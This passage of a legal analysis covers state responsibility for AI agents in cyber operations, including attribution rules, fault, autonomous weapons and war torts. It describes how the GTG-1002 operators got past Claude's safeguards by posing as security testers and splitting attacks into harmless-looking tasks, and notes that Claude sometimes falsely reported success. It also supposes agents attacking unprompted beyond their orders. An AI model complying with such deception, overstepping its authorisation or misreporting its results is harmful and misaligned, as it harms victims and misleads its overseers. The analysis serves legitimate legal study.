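If the agent was under State A's military command, State B does not need to identify the officer or show that anyone knew the agent had entered a hospital. A standing order to avoid hospitals would not protect State A either. But the intrusion would probably fall outside Article 4 if an officer had used the agent to extort money from the hospital for personal gain.

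**Contractor.** Whether State A is responsible depends largely on legal documents. If its law authorises the company to conduct offensive operations, State A is responsible even if the agent causes more damage than anyone intended. But Haataja notes that the conduct would be private if the company added ransomware to make money for itself. If the hospital received a ransom demand, the company might be enriching itself or disguising a government operation, so investigators would need to find out who approved the demand and who received the payments. If the company only supplied the agent and soldiers launched it, Article 4 applies.

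To attribute the militia's intrusion to State A, State B would need evidence such as messages in which State A's officers set the agent's goal or ordered the campaign to begin. Proof that State A trained the militia and gave it the agent would not be enough, although that support might itself be unlawful.

State A's later conduct could change the result. If its government endorsed the attack and had the militia withhold the decryption keys until State B made a concession, the continuing denial of access could become State A's act under Article 11. The ICJ reasoned similarly about the hostages in Tehran.

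An AI company might give its agent this goal in a badly designed security test. State B could pursue the company in national courts, and could also complain that State A had failed to exercise due diligence. State A would not be responsible for the intrusion itself merely because it owned shares in the company. If a ministry had asked the company to run the test against State B's real networks, Article 8 would apply.

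### Separate findings for machine, unit and commander

Malik and colleagues set out a "Tripartite Attribution Framework" that divides an investigation into three findings, each of which requires its own evidence:

- The technical finding identifies the state whose system carried out the operation. It requires several independent pieces of forensic evidence that point to the same state.
- The operational finding identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. It requires a documented record of the authorisation and relies on Article 4.
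- The command finding asks whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use. It relies on Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court.

The paper applies the framework to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that maintained access to US critical infrastructure. The technical evidence is strong for Stuxnet, sufficient for NotPetya and weak for Volt Typhoon. The public record does not establish the operational or command finding for any of the three.

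Separating the findings discourages investigators from treating a match in computer code as proof of who gave the order. But a victim should not have to establish all three before holding a state responsible. Article 4 does not require an authorisation document or the name of a commander. If attribution depended on the operational finding, governments would benefit from keeping their records secret.

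The command finding concerns an individual's criminal responsibility, which is a separate area of law from state responsibility. It would also be difficult to establish for autonomous systems. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the Yugoslavia tribunal, under its own statute, did not accept a commander's knowledge of some general risk as enough. The Rome Statute's standard is broader, but an agent working at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

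They also propose a non-legal review, in which governments would notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems. This would at least create a record outside the executive. They compare oversight bodies in six countries and find that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such notice now, and only for some operations.

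### Treaty wording on autonomous cyber weapons

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty wording under which a state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon is responsible for harm the weapon causes when it acts autonomously within the limits of that authorisation. The state would be responsible even if no human took part in the individual targeting decision. The state could escape responsibility by proving both that it had sufficient human control over the system at deployment and that the harm came from an action "outside the system's programmed operational parameters".

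The authors measure human control with a score between 0 and 1. It combines how well the state understands the system (25%), can predict its actions (25%), can override it (30%), has time to intervene (10%) and can audit it afterwards (10%). The score must exceed a threshold that rises with the likelihood that the targets are civilian:

threshold = 0.7π + 0.28

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-like target is civilian. The constant 0.28 comes from the weight on override and an assumed minimum ratio of 15 to 1 between military advantage and harm. The threshold is 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. The eleven past operations in the study scored between 0.19 and 0.66, while a hypothetical, carefully governed defensive system scored 0.91. The weights and scores are meant only as illustrations. In the same study, three instances of a language model rated the hypothetical system lower,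 at 0.80 to 0.82.

The wording would help victims by ruling out the argument that nobody is responsible because a machine chose the target, and by requiring the deploying state to prove that the exception applies. Placing the burden on that state is sensible because it has access to the software used in the attack, and victims rarely do.

The exception is a serious weakness because it would make the proposal less protective than existing law when an agent breaks out of its programmed limits. Suppose a cyber command authorises an agent to attack a set of targets for which π is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.63, and a system scoring 0.91 passes. If the agent breaks out of its limits and locks a hospital's records, the state could satisfy both conditions and avoid responsibility under the treaty. Under Articles 4 and 7, the same intrusion would be the state's act.

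A state could also reduce its responsibility by drafting a narrow authorisation, because the main rule covers only harm within the authorisation. It would be better to remove the exception and use the control score only where the underlying obligation requires care, as evidence of whether the state took proper care. The score would then not affect whether the act was the state's.

The proposal would not help much with private attackers. Nayak and colleagues exclude the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, because a criminal affiliate carried it out and neither Article 4 nor Article 8 applied. They do not settle what evidence should be enough to attribute an operation to a state, but they think a treaty should exclude accusations based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test.

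### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful or indiscriminate arms. In 2019 a group of government experts produced eleven guiding principles but could not agree on a definition of the weapons.

The group dealt with responsibility more directly in its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes. The group said that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts involving these weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law.

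The statement fits the tool view, because the duties remain with people, not the machine. However, it does not settle how to attribute an autonomous system's conduct, because an "internationally wrongful act" of a state is by definition already attributable to that state. It therefore leaves open which human decision counts and what happens when a proxy deploys the weapon.

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to hold talks aimed at regulating autonomous weapons by 2028, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). But the United States, Russia and Israel opposed stronger terms, and the final text did not settle whether future measures would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference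 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

Even a binding treaty might not cover the hospital intrusion. Liivoja and Väljataga observed in 2021 that the government experts had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the new talks concern lethal systems. Unless states widen the talks, the victim of an AI agent that locks patient records will still have to rely on the general rules of attribution.

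## AI errors and state fault, 2021–2026

To hold a state responsible for an AI agent's act, a victim must show both that the act is attributable to the state and that it breached an obligation of that state. The state may reply that nobody intended or foresaw what the agent did. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general rule on fault, so whether that reply succeeds depends on the obligation.

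Suppose State A's military runs an AI agent to defend its networks. An intruder hijacks a server in State C without the owner's knowledge and uses it to break into those networks. State C had no part in the intrusion. The agent pursues the intruder and disables the server, although no officer ordered this or knew about it. The server also controlled the cooling system of a chemical plant, where a fire breaks out and injures twelve workers.

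| Obligation | Does fault matter? | Is State A in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | Probably not | Probably |
| Non-intervention | Yes, the state must intend to coerce | No |
| Ban on force | Disputed | Yes, if intent is unnecessary and the fire was foreseeable |
| Rules on attacks in war | Often, because they require reasonable care | Depends on its precautions, if these rules apply at all |

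### Sovereignty and non-intervention

Van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!, asks whether the obligations that protect sovereignty require intent or any other mental element, and seeks the elements of a violation in governments' published positions. Denmark, for example, considers mainly the nature and effects of an operation and does not require coercion.

On this view, State C can cite the fire as physical damage on its territory. It can also argue that disabling a suspect's server is police work, which State A had no right to do there. Neither argument depends on what State A's officers intended.

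The best reply is that governments wrote their positions with deliberate operations in mind, so their silence about intent is weak evidence of their views on accidents. And if any unauthorised access were enough for a breach, as France argues, a state would be in breach whenever one of its programs accidentally entered a foreign system. But that is a better argument for a threshold of harm than for a requirement of intent, because a threshold would excuse trivial accidents and still protect State C from a serious one.

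Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Van Benthem suggests that such designations may affect how obligations derived from sovereignty apply.

The rule of non-intervention is different because it prohibits coercion, and it is hard to coerce a government by accident. New Zealand treats coercive intention as a critical element of the rule, but accepts that an operation's effects may sometimes be evidence of that intention. State A did not try to force State C to do anything, so it has not breached this rule. It could be in breach if it learned that its agent was disabling State C's election systems and let the agent continue in order to influence the result.

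### Does the ban on force require intent?

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state can breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter without intending to use force, though most specialists think intent is required. Buchan's test is whether the state caused sufficiently serious harm to people, property or infrastructure. Under this test, sending an AI agent into a foreign network is not in itself a use of force, but causing a fire that injures twelve people probably is.

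"Intent" could mean three things here:

- **Specific intent:** the state meant to hit the target it hit.
- **Hostile intent:** the state meant to use force against the country it hit, even if it struck the wrong target there.
- **General intent:** the state meant to use force against someone.

State A would not be responsible under any of the three standards if it never meant its agent to use force. If it had sent the agent to wreck equipment in State B and the agent had struck State C by mistake, State A would be responsible to State C only under the general intent standard.

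Writers who have considered whether the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires hostile intent usually argue that it does. They note that the ban grew out of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy. They also compare it with the ban on threats and the rule of non-intervention, both of which require intent. Buchan replies that Article 2(4) is broader than the Pact, and that force can be unlawful without being coercive or following a threat.

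State practice is harder to interpret. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had outdated maps. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law but did not specifically cite the ban on force. Those who think a breach of that ban requires hostile intent infer that China saw no breach, since the United States had not meant to attack China. Buchan points out that China called the bombing unlawful "whether deliberate or not" and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. These statements suggest that all three states thought fault was irrelevant, but the evidence is thin because governments rarely choose their legal terms carefully the day after a bombing.

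When Cameroon sued Nigeria over troops in the disputed Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria argued instead that it had honestly believed the territory was its own, or had at least made a reasonable mistake. The argument implies that a state must be at least negligent to breach the ban. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) awarded the territory to Cameroon in 2002 without deciding the point.

Buchan's best evidence is more recent and comes from the national positions on cyber operations, none of which requires intent or negligence for a use of force. Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to expected effects. The United States listed intent in 2012, but only as one factor among several.

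Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, also prefers a test based on effects and foreseeability. Marques argues that evidence of intent may not exist, because an AI system's behaviour can emerge from its training data and surroundings in ways nobody can reconstruct. That overstates the difficulty, because the relevant intent would be that of the officials who deployed the system, which investigators can look for in orders and messages. Buchan argues more convincingly that requiring fault would leave State C without the Charter's protection whenever a machine made the mistake. Buchan's rule is more workable, but states have not clearly accepted it.

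### Did the agent cause the fire?

Buchan relies on causation to keep a state from being responsible for every consequence of deploying an agent when fault is not required. Causation is separate from attribution. The military's conduct is already attributed to State A, and causation determines which effects of that conduct State A is responsible for.

State A is a factual cause of the fire because the fire would not have happened but for its decision to deploy the agent. The intruder is also a factual cause, but that does not help State A, because an event can have several necessary causes.

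The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If State D had independently disabled the same server at the same moment as State A, each state could say that the fire would have happened without its own act. Some lawyers would instead ask whether State A's act was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the fire. Both states' acts would meet this second test, but there is little sign that international courts have adopted it.

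Legal causation asks whether the fire was too remote from State A's conduct to make it responsible. Buchan finds three versions of the test in court decisions and national positions:

| Test | Support | Result for the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Norway, and the ICJ on compensation | Doubtful, because the damage came from the loss of cooling |
| Proximity | United States | Unclear, because nothing defines how close is close enough |
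| Reasonable foreseeability | Australia, New Zealand and the African Union | Probably met, because intruders often use hijacked servers that do other work |

Buchan prefers foreseeability because governments can apply it before they launch an operation. The test is what a reasonable state would have foreseen, not what State A's officers foresaw. If State A had not tested the agent well enough to predict its behaviour, almost any resulting harm would count as foreseeable. In Buchan's analogy, a state whose surveillance drone crashes in a storm is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if it was a freak event.

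A third party might also trick State A's agent into treating the plant's server as hostile. On Buchan's view, State A is still responsible if it should have expected the trick, perhaps because the same one had worked before, but not if the agent had passed thorough tests and resisted similar tricks in earlier use. Marques is stricter, because security researchers have already documented the common ways of manipulating AI systems. On this view, only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might relieve State A of responsibility.

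Buchan distinguishes foreseeability from negligence, since a careful state can still be responsible for harm it should have expected. For example, a state might plant malware in a closed network and take reasonable steps to keep it there. If a technician accidentally lets it out, the state is responsible for the damage abroad, because malware is known to escape. The distinction is less clear when a third party interferes, because thorough testing can then excuse the state. In that case, State A's responsibility would depend largely on its own test records.

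Buchan also discussed agents that develop the ability to attack without their developers intending it, but treated them as a problem for future technology. The company incidents of 2026 make it much harder to dismiss an unprompted attack as unforeseeable.

### Attacks during a war

If the agent's operation formed part of an armed conflict, State A would also have to follow the rules on attacks. It could not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects, or launch an attack expected to cause them excessive harm, and it would have to take feasible precautions.

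Many of these rules allow for error. Lawyers broadly agree that a commander must act in good faith and decide as a reasonable commander would have with the information available. Under that standard, an honest and reasonable mistake about a target would not be a violation, even if civilians died. The same AI error can therefore be unlawful in peacetime but lawful in war.

Commanders who use an autonomous system have to make their judgement earlier. Someone who approves an individual strike can look at the target, but someone who releases an autonomous system has to rely on tests, the limits built into the system and knowledge of where it will operate. If tests had shown that a targeting system mistook ambulances for fuel trucks one time in five, an attack on an ambulance would not be a reasonable mistake merely because nobody expected the system to meet that particular vehicle.

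States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol sets no minimum level of reliability, so reviewers must decide whether a system that recognises lawful targets 80% of the time is good enough for its intended use, or whether it must recognise them every time. Reviewers have good reason to demand very high confidence in an autonomous weapon, because a person might not check each attack.

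Stuxnet's designers built limits into the malware in advance. It spread beyond its target, but it delivered its payload only where it found particular industrial software, and it had a self-destruct mechanism. An AI agent that chooses its own route and methods is harder to confine this way.

### Mistaken self-defence by an AI system

Suppose State A deploys armed underwater drones that fire when they detect an imminent attack. Two of State B's warships pass lawfully through State A's territorial sea. The drones misclassify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. State A meant its drones to use force, but only in self-defence, and there was no attack.

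Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that responds with force to an attack that did not occur is responsible, however careful it was. The other reading excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* supports this second reading for cyber operations, since it assesses the decision by the information available at the time.

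The main precedent dates from July 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter. The United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack. Several other governments, including those of the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate, but added that even a mistake would have been too grossly negligent to excuse.

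The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrow excuse for on-the-spot defensive reactions when the state had no time to deliberate, in the sense of Webster's letters about the *Caroline*. This excuse is reasonable for a ship's crew with minutes to decide, but it fits State A's drones badly because State A had years to decide whether to build them and let them fire without approval.

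If the excuse covers AI systems at all, it should therefore depend on how State A designed, tested and deployed them. A reasonable state would use enough good data and test the drones in realistic conditions. It would make sure that they fired only when necessary and used no more force than the threat required. A stricter standard, known as "abundance of caution", would also require it to:

- set very high confidence levels for the system's performance;
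- have friendly hackers try to break into the system;
- test the system against a hostile autonomous system.

The last check matters because two systems can escalate an encounter that neither government wanted. One state's drones might jam another's sonar, receive warning shots and then return fire. The stricter standard is easier to justify when an error could start a war, though little state practice supports it yet.

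State A might instead plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state contributed to the situation by its own conduct or assumed the risk of it. A government that lets drones fire without human approval has probably assumed the risk of a malfunction.

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East earlier in the year. Intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the US military had not confirmed the account. If the account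 is accurate, boarding the ship would still have been a human decision, and the chatbot's error would have mattered mainly as evidence of how carefully officials had checked the intelligence.

The victim of an AI accident could also mistake it for a deliberate attack. Cory Alpert, in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, observes that Australia had weeks to investigate an AI agent's intrusion into a government website, but leaders in a military crisis may have minutes. The law gives them some reason to wait. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the ICJ counted the lack of proof that a missile or mine had been aimed at American ships against the American claim of self-defence. An accident may therefore breach the ban on force without being an armed attack. If the agent has already stopped, a forcible response is also unlikely to be necessary.

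### Precautions for autonomous cyber agents

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* finds that offensive operations are often easier to keep lawful than automatic "hack-backs", in which a defensive system strikes at an intruder's computers. Planners of an offensive operation generally know its expected effects in advance and can design the software around them, whereas a hack-back system must make complex legal and factual assessments during the intrusion.

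In the chemical plant example, the agent would have had to recognise that the server belonged to an innocent company and work out what else the server controlled. State A would also have needed a legal basis for acting in State C. Countermeasures were unavailable because State C had done nothing wrong, and a plea of necessity would fail if State A could have protected itself by disconnecting its own network.

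The simplest precaution is to confine the agent to State A's own systems, where international law does not prevent it from blocking traffic, removing malware or repairing damage. If State A wants the agent to act abroad, it could require a person to approve each new network, prevent the agent from copying itself and set a time limit on its authority. State A should also keep logs that investigators can read.

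Humans will not always be able to approve each action an AI agent takes. In 2019 a NATO research group published a design for agents that can defend military networks even when human control is unavailable. Limits set in advance matter most for such agents, but few governments have published any policy on them. The US directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

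### War torts

Even good precautions will not prevent every serious mistake. In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so there might be nobody to convict of a war crime. She proposed adding a form of liability modelled on tort law, the part of domestic law that compensates people for wrongful injury. States would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove fault.

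Marques argues that there is no legal gap, because a state that deploys an AI system is already responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible when a machine makes a mistake.

But the answer is incomplete for war, because if the law excuses reasonable mistakes about targets, villagers whose homes are destroyed by a well-tested weapon may currently have no claim. Victims of mistaken self-defence may also have no claim if a reasonable mistake is an excuse there. Crootof's proposal would help these victims only if its strict liability also covered attacks that the reasonable commander standard now excuses.

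International law requires compensation without fault in a few areas. States have accepted such liability for damage their space objects cause on Earth. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on suspicion of piracy, but the merchant ship is entitled to compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it. Governments also sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability.

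Compensation for war torts would cost states far more than compensation for boarding the wrong ship, and states have not adopted the proposal. Strict liability could discourage armies from using an autonomous weapon even where it would kill fewer civilians than the alternative. Supporters could reply that an army confident in its weapon's accuracy should expect few claims. More seriously, a rich government might treat compensation as the price of continuing to use a dangerous system. Paying compensation should therefore not replace a state's duty to stop unlawful attacks.

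Crootof has also proposed state liability for "international cybertorts", cyber acts that cause significant harm across borders, whether or not they are unlawful. One aim is to make victims less likely to retaliate. Under this proposal, State C could seek compensation for the fire without having to accuse State A of using force.

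## State-linked and criminal hackers using commercial AI, 2025–2026

Hackers who use AI agents usually want the intrusions that follow, so a victim has little trouble showing intent. Finding out whom the hackers work for is harder. In mid-September 2025, the American company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its AI model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published two months later, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002.

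### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was testing defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Most of their tools were publicly available security software.

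Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators kept four decisions for themselves:

- which organisations to target;
- whether to move from scouting a network to breaking into it;
- whether to use stolen passwords to go further into the network;
- which data to take and keep.

In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

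Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. Its report calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, and says there are signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions, but it does not set out the evidence for the link to China. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without evidence and said that China opposes hacking. The objection has some merit here, because outsiders cannot check how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

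### Was the campaign China's act?

"State-sponsored" is not a legal category and could describe intelligence officers, a company under contract or private hackers who receive money from a ministry. The officers' conduct would be attributable to China under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, and the company's might be under Article 5 or 8. Funding alone would not make the private hackers' conduct attributable to China, because it does not give a state effective control of an operation.

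| Rule | What a victim state would have to prove | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | The operators belonged to a Chinese state organ and acted officially | Personnel records or internal communications of an intelligence service |
| Article 5 | Chinese law gave the operators' company governmental authority, and the company was using it | The law in question and the company's official assignment |
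| Article 8 | Chinese officials ordered, directed or controlled the intrusions | A target list from an official, or messages approving a break-in |

Nothing in Anthropic's report meets any of these tests. The best lead is the handover to other teams. If those teams belonged to an intelligence service that had ordered the break-ins, Article 8 would probably apply. If the service only bought the access afterwards, the original break-ins would not be attributable to China, but anything the service's officers then did inside the networks would be.

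Attribution depends on the hackers' relationship with the state, so the high share of work they automated with Claude does not affect it. An operator's approval of a break-in still counts if it took only two minutes. GTG-1002 is an easier case than an agent that picks its own targets, because people chose the victims and authorised each major step.

Automation may affect the evidence, though. A smaller team leaves fewer witnesses and fewer messages between colleagues, but Claude kept structured records of the services it found, the passwords it collected and the progress of each attack. Investigators could use these records to establish what the operators asked for. They would first have to check them against the victims' systems, since Claude's claims of success were sometimes false.

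Even if China was behind the campaign, it may not have breached international law. CCDCOE's *Scenario 14*, which analyses a fictional ransomware campaign, notes that espionage between states is not in itself unlawful. The successful intrusions would be violations under France's view of sovereignty. A government that requires physical damage or interference with public functions for a violation would probably disagree, since the hackers copied data and left the systems running. Most of the thirty targets might have no claim under either view, because Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

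### How much weight a company's accusation carries

A company's accusation has no legal effect between states. Anthropic cannot demand reparation from China or take countermeasures, and a government that acts on the company's word bears the risk that the company is wrong.

The accusation can still be evidence. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said it would treat evidence from a single source with caution and preferred contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge. Anthropic is a good witness to what the operators did with Claude, because it could examine their accounts. It had no comparable access to any dealings between the operators and a Chinese ministry. The company also has a commercial interest, since its report recommends AI for cyber defence, which is a reason to seek confirmation of its findings but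 not to dismiss them.

Publicity can make an accusation seem better supported than it is. Risky Business' *When do cyber campaigns cross a line* reported that Congress called Anthropic to testify. In July 2026, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) attributed the campaign to "China-linked groups". A government that wants to rely on the accusation needs independent evidence, and later references that repeat Anthropic's conclusion do not provide it.

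Anthropic's later paper, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. The professional appearance of GTG-1002 is therefore weaker evidence of government backing than it would have been a few years earlier.

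The 2026 report describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. They targeted about fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched the interests of a state intelligence service. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. All of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims in China. Its members might have been working for the state, building a portfolio or hoping to sell what they found, and the report doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which.

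The evidence for state responsibility is stronger in the case of GTG-20006. This group attacked government, defence and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain have identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. If both links are correct, the hackers are a state organ and Article 4 applies. A victim would still have to test each link, since "consistent with" falls short of a firm attribution.

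Stolen accounts can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's records would initially point to those customers, so if one had been a defence ministry, a hasty investigator might have accused the wrong government.

### The supplier and its home state

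A company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not itself commit the attacks its customers carry out with it. GTG-1002 chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic could face claims under national law if it had been careless, but only for its own conduct rather than the hackers'.

Anthropic's sales of access to Claude are not acts of the United States, because Anthropic is a private company and was not exercising governmental authority or following official instructions when it made them.

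A state can also be responsible for helping another state break international law. Article 16 applies only if the other state commits the wrongful act, the helping state gives its help "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act", and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it. Article 16 would not apply if GTG-1002 was a private gang, or if its spying did not breach any of China's international obligations.

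Lawyers disagree about the state of mind that Article 16 requires. Its text mentions only knowledge, but the International Law Commission says in its commentary that the state must give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. The Commission adds that a state providing aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. Some lawyers would accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge, so that a government could not avoid responsibility by refusing to read a warning.

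On any of these views, a government would itself have to provide the help, and would have to know, or deliberately avoid learning, that a particular state was using it for a particular kind of unlawful operation. General awareness that hackers misuse AI is not enough. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ distinguished complicity, which requires positive action, from failure to prevent, which can consist of doing nothing.

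Suppose an AI company tells its government that a foreign army is using its model to disable a neighbour's hospitals. The government orders the company to leave the accounts open for three weeks so that its spies can watch. The government knows what the army is doing, and the order is its own act. If knowledge is enough, the government is probably responsible under Article 16. If it must also want the attacks to succeed, it may not be. The knowledge test is better, because the hospitals suffer the same harm whether the government wanted it or accepted it in order to gather intelligence.

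If the government had merely ignored the company's warning, Article 16 would not apply. The neighbour would have to argue that the government had breached its duty of due diligence, a duty whose application to cyberspace is disputed.

The US government has considerable power over American suppliers. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that, in early July 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals, which effectively disabled the models for every customer. The power to issue such an order makes it harder for the United States to say that it could do nothing about a known attacker, although it does not make customers' attacks acts of the United States.

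Knowledge is the weaker point in a claim against the home state. In February 2026 the US government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack had used novel AI capabilities, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Reports from suppliers could provide some of this information. A government that received a report naming an attacker and its victims could no longer claim that it did not know about the attack.

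### How criminal gangs use AI

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or threaten to publish stolen data, then demand payment. AI has made the break-in easier, but collecting the money still requires experience. Lawfare describes a hacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks with the help of language models, and another in Ethiopia who hacked at least fourteen companies. Both struggled to turn their access into cash, whereas established extortion groups already know how to negotiate.

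Anthropic reported in 2026 that one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, used AI agents to do nearly all the work in its attacks. According to the report, the affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. It also copied login tokens for more than forty corporate networks in about 34 hours.

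Victims can seldom connect such gangs to a state. The CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) examined 290 groups and individuals and found too little data to link 42% of them to any country. It linked the other 168 to 40 countries, most often Russia, but warned that a link to a country does not imply affiliation with its government.

Russia's treatment of these gangs has also changed. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes Russian arrests and seizures after an international police campaign began in May 2024. It also reports that senior gang members often had relationships with Russian intelligence services. Such a relationship is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show that an official ordered a particular attack. A gang leader might build ties with officials mainly to avoid arrest.

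### Adding up many small attacks

Most ransomware attacks are too small to count as a use of force, let alone an armed attack, but the accumulation of events doctrine lets a victim assess a series of related attacks together. Israel invoked it in the 1970s to justify bombing Palestine Liberation Organization strongholds in Lebanon after a series of small raids, according to Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023).

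Several governments have applied to cyber operations the idea that smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack. Angela Morello's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (Lieber Institute, 2024) surveys their statements. France accepts that several cyberattacks may together be grave enough to be an armed attack, and NATO's leaders said much the same in 2021. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that attacks can be added together if there is convincing evidence that they came from the same source or from sources acting in concert. It leaves open whether operations that cause no death or destruction can qualify as armed attacks. Singapore thinks they can in limited circumstances.

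*The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges* (Lubin and O. Y., August 2026) extended the argument to AI-enabled ransomware. It argues that international law must adapt to capture the cumulative injury of a campaign. AI agents can split one campaign into many small attacks, and if lawyers assess each attack separately, the harm may never reach a legal threshold. An attacker could then escape the more serious rules by telling the agents to keep each attack small.

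Outside the law of self-defence, a victim state might rely on Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers a breach made up of several acts or omissions. It could then claim reparation without claiming a right to use force. But the International Law Commission confined Article 15 to obligations that concern a pattern of conduct, such as the bans on genocide and apartheid. The article does not turn a series of lawful or trivial acts into a violation of a rule that applies to each act separately. The victim would therefore need to show that sovereignty, for example, protects a state against the combined effect of small intrusions, and governments have not settled that question.

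The larger problem is attribution. Opinio Juris says aggregation may be appropriate when the acts are attributable to a single state. If a military unit locked the records of 400 small clinics, the victim state could add up the harm and would have a much stronger claim than one based on any single clinic's losses. If a private gang did it, adding up the harm would not make the attacks attributable to a state.

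In a CCDCOE scenario, ransomware from a group in State B disables a court, a transport department and hospital systems in State A. Several patients suffer preventable injuries because surgeons cannot operate in time. The group's methods resemble those of an earlier operation attributed to State B, whose government praises the hackers. Even taking the campaign as a whole, CCDCOE finds no basis for attributing it to State B. It also thinks the campaign is unlikely to be a use of force, partly because the injuries were few and indirect.

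In *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Paul Ducheine, a Dutch general and military lawyer, proposes that incidents caused by different attackers can together count as one armed attack. In his hypothetical, NATO treats three incidents in Europe on one day in 2031 as a single armed attack, although different people carried them out: a sabotaged phone update, ransomware on the railways and a power cut. Ducheine requires the attackers to be sufficiently related, perhaps through a common goal or a coordinated campaign under some kind of unified command, and acknowledges that this may be hard to prove.

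A common goal seems too loose a requirement for ransomware, since every gang wants money. Requiring unified command is safer. It could cover affiliates who take orders from the same leader, but not strangers who rent the same malware or use the same AI model. The ShinyHunters affiliates are still a difficult case, because Anthropic considers them part of one overall operation even though they used different tools and appeared to work separately.

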